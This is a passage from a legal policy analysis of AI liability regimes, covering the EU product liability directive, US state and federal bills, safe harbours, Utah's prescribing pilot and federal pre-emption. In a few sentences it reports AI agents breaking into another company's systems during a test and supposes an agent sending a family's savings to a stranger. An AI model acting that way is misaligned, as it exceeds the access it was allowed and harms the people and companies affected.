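Disclosure would not have been enough without the presumptions. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the Commission's research centre, examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They found that an expert would struggle to establish what the victim needed to prove even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs, because a machine-learning system finds statistical patterns instead of following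 written rules that someone can check. They concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

The Commission decided against the stronger step of making manufacturers prove that their products were safe, because it feared this would raise prices and discourage innovation. It estimated that a package including that step would add €42 million to €83 million a year to manufacturers' insurance premiums, against €14 million to €29 million for the package it chose. Its estimates of extra compensation were much vaguer, ranging from €0.2 million to €43.5 million for the chosen package, so they give little indication of how much victims would gain. The choice was mostly a political compromise. About 95% of consumer groups, NGOs and members of the public told the Commission that complex products made proof difficult, compared with 38% of businesses.

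The presumptions also address AI doctors that keep poor records. If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so, the court presumes a defect. This is stronger than the American approach Berz describes, in which a court may draw a conclusion from missing evidence.

### Interim rules that the directive rejects

The directive displaces two interim rules that have helped AI companies elsewhere. No contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap like the one in OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms would have no effect on a claim under the directive. A developer also could not rely on a licence that leaves the final decision to the doctor, as the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise* did. Warnings protect companies less too. A company cannot make a defective product safe by listing its risks, whereas warnings helped the developers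 win in Georgia and Hangzhou. Those two cases involved false statements and no physical injury, however, and the directive would not have covered them.

The directive keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but makes it harder to use. Manufacturers must now show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as they controlled the product, and developers that can still send updates count as controlling their software. The defence that a defect probably arose after sale no longer covers defects caused by the manufacturer's own updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety.

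### Old and new rules side by side

The new directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern anything sold or put into use earlier. Both allow claims for ten years in most cases, so courts could apply the old rules to some products until late 2036.

An AI product already in use can come under the new rules, because a substantial modification makes a product legally new, including one made through a software update or the AI's own continued learning. The robot in the Tallinn collision was in use in October 2026, so the bus passengers must rely on the old rules. If Starship later changed its software and this created a new hazard that the original risk assessment had not foreseen, somebody hurt by the same robot afterwards could use the new rules. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates count as substantial.

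EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August.

| Progress by August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
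| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were expecting to finish in the autumn. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has the same deadline although it is outside the EU. A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a country passes a law to carry it out, so in a country that misses the deadline, someone injured by an AI product would still have to sue under the old law. Judges must, however, read that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

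Some older national rules may survive even where countries meet the deadline. The directive generally forbids both stricter and weaker rules, but Denmark proposes to keep its rule that a distributor must prove it did not make a defective product dangerous. Denmark relies on a provision that preserves national claims based on something other than a defect. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the directive allows. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether some other national differences are lawful.

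### The missing half of the EU's plan

Many of the AI cases decided so far would fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A European in the position of Jake Moffatt, who lost money by believing Air Canada's chatbot, could not claim under it. Neither could a job applicant with a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday.

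The Commission had planned a second law for such people, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed on the same day. The directive would have made existing negligence claims under national law easier to win, without creating any new right to sue. Such claims can cover any kind of loss that a country recognises and any careless party, including a deployer. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant proved that the company had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

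If a hiring program rejected an applicant because of a bias the employer should have noticed, the Commission's proposal would still have required the applicant to prove the employer's carelessness, but not how that carelessness led to the rejection. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claimants now depend on 27 national legal systems, some of which ease the burden of proof in discrimination cases and many of which do little for people who have lost money.

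The EU has also delayed part of the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The AI Act does not provide compensation, but its duties include keeping logs and testing for accuracy, and a breach of a mandatory safety rule triggers the product directive's presumption of a defect. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of these duties until they apply, so the delay weakens the new directive in its first years, except where other safety rules, such as those on medical devices, already impose similar duties.

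### Laws against blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that it did so autonomously. They may still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. Utah's 2024 act contains a similar rule, limited to consumer protection.

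Utah's and California's laws both reject the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, which the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* understood Air Canada to be making. Utah's legislative process began in January, and the governor signed the act four weeks after the *Moffatt* ruling, so there was little time to borrow from it. California had more time, but its statute cites no case.

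Interim rules and AI liability laws more likely drew on a common source. Legal scholars had widely rejected the idea of holding an AI itself responsible well before 2024. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a 2015 article which found that neither national nor international law recognised AI as a legal person, and the Commission's expert group concluded in 2019 that giving AI that status was unnecessary. The Hangzhou court later took the same view in a case about a chatbot's promise to pay.

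AB 316 may change few outcomes, because American courts had not been accepting this defence. The law would matter more if a company argued that its AI agent had made a decision nobody at the company foresaw or wanted. It would stop the company from blaming the agent, but the company could still present the same facts to the jury as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

Colorado's 2024 act requires developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination. The standard comes from negligence, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under the act. The governor signed it in May, two months before Judge Lin let Mobley's main claims against Workday proceed, so her ruling cannot have influenced it. The bill closely resembled one that failed in Connecticut the same spring.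 In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026 to give itself time to reconsider the duties.

### Bills that would make AI a product

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle by statute what Garcia had to argue before Judge Conway. According to the National Law Review, the bill would apply ordinary product liability standards to AI developers, including claims over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about the product. Deployers who misuse an AI would also be liable. Injured people could sue in federal court, alone or as a group, and so could the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general.

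The bill has a clearer connection to Garcia's testimony than to the ruling in her case. She testified about her son's death to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired, about two weeks before the senators introduced the bill. The ruling had come four months earlier and took a similar position, but that similarity and the timing are the only evidence that it shaped the text. Similarly, the injuries and the number of lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield influenced Congress more than any court ruling did.

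Even if a statute classified AI as a product, a developer sued by a family like hers could still argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. *Garcia* left that question open, and a statute cannot override the Constitution.

New Jersey's A5607 would also let people bring product liability claims over chatbots, and would add rules on chatbot content and user data. A committee of the state's General Assembly approved the bill on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction, and sent it to a second committee, which examines spending. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reproduces a National Law Review summary, in which supporters trace the bill to a model text by the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's media. The documented influence on the bill is therefore a group of advocates.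 They may have had *Garcia* in mind, since claims like Garcia's would benefit most, but a model bill can spread to other states whether or not courts there agree with the judge in that case. The Uniform Aeronautics Act spread strict liability for falling aircraft this way in the 1920s.

In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties went further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. That argument does not depend on how courts have treated such attacks. Criminal liability would be hard to apply, because most serious offences require intent or recklessness, and a developer whose agent broke into another company's systems during a test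 might have had neither. Congress could avoid this difficulty by making it an offence to run an agent without adequate controls, much as the SEC penalised Knight Capital under its market access rule for its controls, not its intentions.

### Bills that would protect developers

Some legislators want to replace ordinary injury law with rules more favourable to developers. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would protect developers from most lawsuits over errors if they published information about how their models work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client.

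Courts had already moved some way in this direction, as in *Sampson*. The RISE Act would make that approach a general rule, though nothing in its main provisions links it to the case. It would also override the rule in *Lohr* that patients can sue over cleared devices, which include nearly all AI medical devices. If a doctor used a cleared AI device that missed a tumour, the Act would probably block the patient's claim against the developer.

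Supporters of the bill can reasonably say that a doctor is better placed than the developer to judge an individual patient, and that published information about a model would help doctors do so. This argument is persuasive when the doctor has time to check the model's result. It is much weaker for errors that only the developer could have found, such as poor accuracy in a group of patients left out of its tests, because the developer would have less reason to look for them. The bill would not protect reckless developers, but it would leave the patient with a claim against a doctor who may have done nothing wrong.

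Florida's SB 1616 is the bill most likely to have been written to undo a particular interim ruling, the *Benavides* verdict, but the only evidence for this is its timing and its fit with Tesla's case. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act take opposite positions on whether developers should be liable to the people their systems harm, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

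## Should legislatures wait, and can an interim rule be built to be replaced?

Waiting for courts to work out the rules is reasonable when victims notice the harm, can trace it to a company and can recover the loss in money, and when enough of their cases end in public rulings. Waiting is a poor plan for catastrophes and for harms that victims never connect with AI. A legislature that is unsure can pass a rule with an expiry date, a trigger or a trial period, but these devices have seldom ended a rule that somebody wanted to keep. The US Congress has also considered stopping the states from passing AI laws, which could lengthen or end the period without dedicated AI law, depending on what federal law put in place of state laws.

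### The case for relying on general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that for centuries people have responded to new machines with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He traces this pattern from the printing press through magazines and elevators to chatbots. In his view, the general law on injury, fraud, contracts and crime already covers most of the harm AI can cause, and changes to it should be "rare, modest, and general".

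He worries about early statutes for several reasons. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and a wrong guess may lock in an early design. Big companies can afford to lobby over the wording, so it tends to suit them and burden their smaller rivals. Correcting the rule is then slow. American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a regulation that they often avoid trying, a problem lawyers call ossification.

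The FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices bears him out, since Congress created it by statute and it has proved hard to replace.

The best reply to Dickinson is that he compares real legislatures with idealised courts. He accuses supporters of regulation of the "nirvana fallacy", which means rejecting a flawed arrangement in favour of an unattainable ideal. But his own alternative depends on judges deciding many cases, each adding a little to the law, and general law cannot adapt this way if cases never reach a judge. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI ended in a settlement, and claims over software were very rare under the EU's old product liability directive.

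Some early statutes are also easy to undo. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then repealed it. The repeal came before *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a federal proposal had singled out the law. The law had been due to take effect only two weeks before that report, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Setting a start date well ahead lets a legislature change its mind with little disruption, which answers part of Dickinson's objection.

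### One liability rule or several?

Judges could also adapt existing law more deliberately. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) mainly argues that courts can decide most AI cases without looking inside the model. A court does not need to know how the software arrived at its output to decide whether a company behaved reasonably, whether a product had a defective design, or whether a statement was defamatory.

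Abraham and Sharkey reject any single rule for everything called AI, whether that rule treats it all as a product, as a service or as immune from liability. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a statute, depending on how the AI is used and what harm it causes. For example, product liability might cover a driverless car that hit a cyclist, and defamation law might cover a chatbot's false statement about a radio host. Sharkey had earlier urged courts to treat AI as a product, but in the joint article that is one rule among several.

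This would be fairer than forcing every case into one category, but people would have to know which category they were in. Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge that injury law has moved towards a single standard of care for centuries, and they leave open whether it can apply several rules to what looks like one subject. The same model may give medical advice, write software and describe a living person in one conversation. Lawyers would argue over which rule applied to each answer, and Judge Conway's distinction between a chatbot's design and its ideas is already hard to maintain.

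Because these models are so versatile, Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He prefers negligence as the main rule because it applies to nearly any risky conduct. Product liability fits badly when a developer is still using a model internally and has sold nothing, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test.

Ramakrishnan would extend negligence in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care over some financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A claimant could also get to a jury by showing only that the model had malfunctioned badly. For example, if an AI agent told to pay a family's bills sent all the family's savings to a stranger, the family could ask a jury to find the developer careless without first identifying a flaw in the training or testing.

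A jury might then treat any bad outcome as proof of carelessness, which would in effect turn negligence into strict liability. Ramakrishnan limits this risk by allowing the shortcut only for conduct that resembles a crime or deliberate wrong, or that plainly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect. The EU's new directive has a similar presumption for obvious malfunctions, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help this household.

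### What lawsuits cannot do

Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits cannot govern the most advanced models and may make them more dangerous. Suppose a developer tests its model and finds that it sometimes helps users write malicious software. It adds safeguards and releases the model, and an attacker gets around them. The test report will be among the first documents a victim's lawyer asks for, while a rival that never ran the test can say it didn't know about the risk. Liability therefore discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, although the public relies on them to do both. He concludes that regulation before release, with officials or independent experts checking the developers' work, is "urgently required".

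The rival is not entirely safe, however, because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). That should keep developers running the tests everyone else runs, but it gives them little reason to look for a danger nobody else has thought of. Ramakrishnan's argument is hard to rebut on that point.

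Lawsuits also deter less when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $500 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. Strict liability would not change this, because the company's assets would still limit what it paid.

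Van der Merwe and colleagues note that other victims, such as someone whose bank password a thief stole using a model, have no way of knowing which system was involved, or that any was. They regard injury law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards. Judges can respond to each new set of facts, and a company that wanted to shape the law in its favor would have to influence courts in many states instead of one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore advise legislatures to be careful about letting compliance with regulations excuse a company from liability.

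### The case for limiting lawsuits

The R Street Institute agrees that courts make poor regulators, but it wants fewer lawsuits. It argues that a precedent may arrive after the technology has changed, that only the largest companies can afford to litigate in the meantime, and that confidential settlements hide what other developers might have learned from the case. It would rely on disclosure scaled to risk, supervised trials, industry standards, quick redress schemes and existing general laws, and keep the courts for serious misconduct. It opposes the AI LEAD Act because it expects developers facing an open-ended duty to adopt the strictest reading of that duty.

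Its model is Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects American internet companies from liability for what other people post on their services. The institute credits this protection with much of the growth of the American digital economy, which it puts at $4.9 trillion.

Section 230 is an awkward example for opponents of early legislation, because Congress passed it when the commercial internet was only a few years old. Its drafters wrote that they meant to overrule a 1995 New York decision that had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post. The statute clearly replaced an interim rule, and its liability shield is still in force 30 years later. Nobody can observe how the American internet would have grown without it. Section 230 also does not transfer easily to AI, since a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own software.

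In Galasso and Luo's study of device makers, mass litigation delayed a defendant's new products but did no lasting damage, which leaves less reason for the fear behind the proposal. R Street also accepts that companies should be liable when a defective system causes a tangible injury. Its dispute with the other scholars is therefore narrower than its language suggests, and mostly concerns intangible harms such as reputational damage.

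### The facts behind the disagreement

These positions depend partly on how soon serious harm will arrive. Dickinson expects familiar wrongs committed with new tools. Ramakrishnan points to Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that risks he had once thought abstract were "clearly here", and called for mandatory testing modelled on aviation. His essay appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Dickinson's theory offers another reading of such calls, since a large company can meet testing rules more easily than a small one, though Amodei could benefit from the rules and still be right about the danger.

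The scholars also differ on how much harm money can repair. A court can compensate someone reasonably well for a broken leg, but it can do less for a bereaved family. It can do almost nothing when a catastrophe bankrupts the company responsible, or when the damage is to an election and there is no single victim. Dickinson's argument is strongest for injuries like the broken leg, and most AI lawsuits so far concern individuals.

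Courts may learn too slowly, since cases can take years. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still pending. Legislatures are not obviously faster. The EU's new product liability directive will start to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed it. But a statute can settle many questions at once, and it does not depend on who sues or settles.

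*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that American judges and state officials lacked the technical knowledge to set standards, and that more than 1,000 draft AI bills, most of them in the states, threatened to create conflicting standards. It urged Congress to act and predicted that court rulings would otherwise become the default. Eighteen months later, Congress has not acted, and the courts have issued few rulings that could serve as a default.

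### Expiry dates and triggers

Expiry dates often fail to make rules temporary because legislators and regulators tend to extend them, as they did with the Price-Anderson Act, Utah's AI act and the SEC's price bands. The dates have been more useful for prompting review.

How much pressure an expiry date creates depends on who loses when the rule lapses. Existing reactors kept their protection whenever Price-Anderson lapsed, so their owners had little to fear. If a rule protects companies, its expiry should remove the protection from all of them, so that they have to argue for renewal and produce the evidence.

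An interim rule can end when a specified event, or trigger, occurs instead of on a fixed date. In 2019 the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a trigger for driverless cars. Ordinary injury law would apply until such cars made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Congress would then override state law on bodily injuries and make manufacturers solely responsible, through a compulsory fund. The advantage is that manufacturers would know the later rule in advance, while courts handled the early crashes.

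In a reply, *Commuting to Mars* (2019), Calo calls the scheme sensible for the way people use cars now but doubts that they will keep using them that way. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected automated cars to follow signals built into the road, and it paid for a successful demonstration in 1997. A liability law written for that future would have been useless. Calo expects companies or cities to own fleets of driverless cars, which may make it harder to distinguish between manufacturer, owner and customer.

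A trigger set at a quarter of registered vehicles would also understate how much fleets drive. If a town had 90 private cars and 10 robotaxis, and each robotaxi drove five times as far as a private car, the robotaxis would be 10% of the vehicles but cover about 36% of the miles (50 of every 140). Most journeys could therefore be driverless before the trigger took effect. A better trigger would count miles or injuries, which the crash reports NHTSA already collects could help measure.

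It also matters whether a trigger takes effect automatically or depends on someone to act. The 1976 device law depended on the FDA to act, so some older high-risk devices went without full approval for decades. Congress has not adopted Abraham and Rabin's proposal, so nobody knows whether legislators would honour an automatic trigger when it came due.

### California's vanishing safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. In theory, it suits a period of uncertainty, because developers get a clear target and experts can raise the standard as they learn.

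California's SB 813 would at first have given civil immunity for harm from any AI that a private body had certified, according to an April 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. The legislative digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also describe a milder version, which would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury occurred. Claimants could have rebutted the presumption. They already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the certificate would mainly have made their evidence less convincing.

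By July 2026 the bill had lost this protection and become a plan for auditing standards, which a new commission would review at least once a year. AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The version that became law on 9 September 2026 is more limited. It gives a California agency until January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Without the protection, developers have less reason to volunteer for assessment, but injured people keep their full right to sue, and the state can see how good the organizations are before deciding what legal weight their approval should carry.

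That order is sensible because safe harbours are hard to withdraw. Members of Congress have tried and failed to reverse *Riegel*, which gives makers of fully approved devices something close to a safe harbour, and many attempts to repeal Section 230 have also failed.

### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah's 2024 AI act created an office that can temporarily relax state rules for a company testing an AI product. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. Utah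 had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

The staged design produces evidence that a lawsuit could not, because it records successes as well as failures, but it can be too small to detect rare harm. If none of the first 500 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, by the statistician's rule of dividing three by the number of patients. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, where serious injury is unlikely, but far too great for letting an AI start patients on heart drugs. To extend the scheme to more dangerous medicines, a state would need larger stages.

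A pilot also leaves open what the rule should be once it ends. Arizona collected almost no evidence from Uber's tests under its governors' orders, and evidence the state had not asked for emerged after a death. Utah's physician reviews are a large improvement, and would help most if the state published the error rates.

### Writing the law down before a case arrives

Lawyers can also reduce uncertainty without new legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, sets out how existing English law applies to new technology. It published its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, and Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*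 notes that the taskforce gives no view on reform.

The taskforce concludes that ordinary contract and negligence law will settle most cases. Mishcon de Reya's *UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026) summarises the harder points. An AI is not a legal person, so a company cannot be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for a careless employee. But a hospital owes patients a duty it cannot pass to anyone else, and would probably be liable for harm its AI did to them even if it had used the AI carefully. If several careless parties contribute to one injury, the victim may need to show only that each contributed materially. Professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have.

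The taskforce's record is good. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, courts and practitioners have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets (2019) and digital securities (2023). Within weeks of the 2019 statement, the High Court adopted its view in *AA v Persons Unknown* that cryptoassets can be property. In December 2025 Parliament passed a short act confirming that digital assets can be property even if they fit neither of the traditional categories. A private group's opinion became a court's interim rule, which Parliament then codified. But whether something can be property is close to a yes-or-no question, while what a developer should have tested before releasing a model depends on facts that no statement can settle in advance.

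The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, has a slower project under way, which its council approved in October 2024 (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). There were too few rulings to restate, so the institute is writing principles to guide decisions where no legislation applies. They will cover only bodily injury and property damage (The ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Advisers met to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026 (American Law Institute, meeting notice for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*).

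Courts can come to treat texts like these as binding. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that the institute's 1998 *Restatement* is "often effectively treated as statute". Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are drafting the AI principles, and both have argued against making strict liability the main rule. The principles may therefore favour negligence, and courts could adopt that preference before many cases have tested it. A published revision date would reduce this risk.

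In Canada, the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) made recommendations that either a court or a legislature could adopt, whichever faced the question first. If a court adopts one, the legislature can later codify the same wording or replace it.

### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

In the United States, Congress could decide how long the gap lasts by displacing state AI laws. Displacing them without a replacement would lengthen the gap, because no dedicated state or federal statute would be in force. Federal duties enacted in their place would end the gap for the subjects they covered. Injured people would also need to know whether general injury law still applied.

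| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill (May 2025) | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
| House draft (June 2026) | Laws targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | Not enacted |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models | Not enacted |

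The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have lengthened the wait for dedicated AI legislation. It exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology, so most injury suits would probably have continued, but states could not have passed an AI statute like the one Colorado had. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a narrower draft in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. General injury law does not target AI development, so families could probably still sue OpenAI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the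 dangers of advanced AI.

The three-year limit makes this pre-emption itself an interim rule, and a better-designed one than Price-Anderson. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so the companies that benefited would have to seek an extension, which they might well get.

The Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to stop the release of unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The power to stop releases resembles the FDA's approval of high-risk devices. If officials had examined a model and allowed its release, the developer could argue, as Medtronic did in *Riegel*, that a jury may not demand a different design. The outcome would depend on the pre-emption and savings clauses. Legislators who want to keep injury suits would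 need to protect them more explicitly than Congress did in 1976.

The administration has also acted without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the department has to persuade judges. In August 2026 the department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

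That challenge relies on the First Amendment, not on pre-emption. Minnesota's law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A judge also refused to suspend a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal.

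Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September little chance remained of a federal law before the November elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive this change, which they think could lead to a federal standard. President Trump can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers, so a federal law would probably need to include both the pre-emption that the administration wants and duties that Democrats will accept. Until one passes, state legislatures remain free to close the gap within their own borders.
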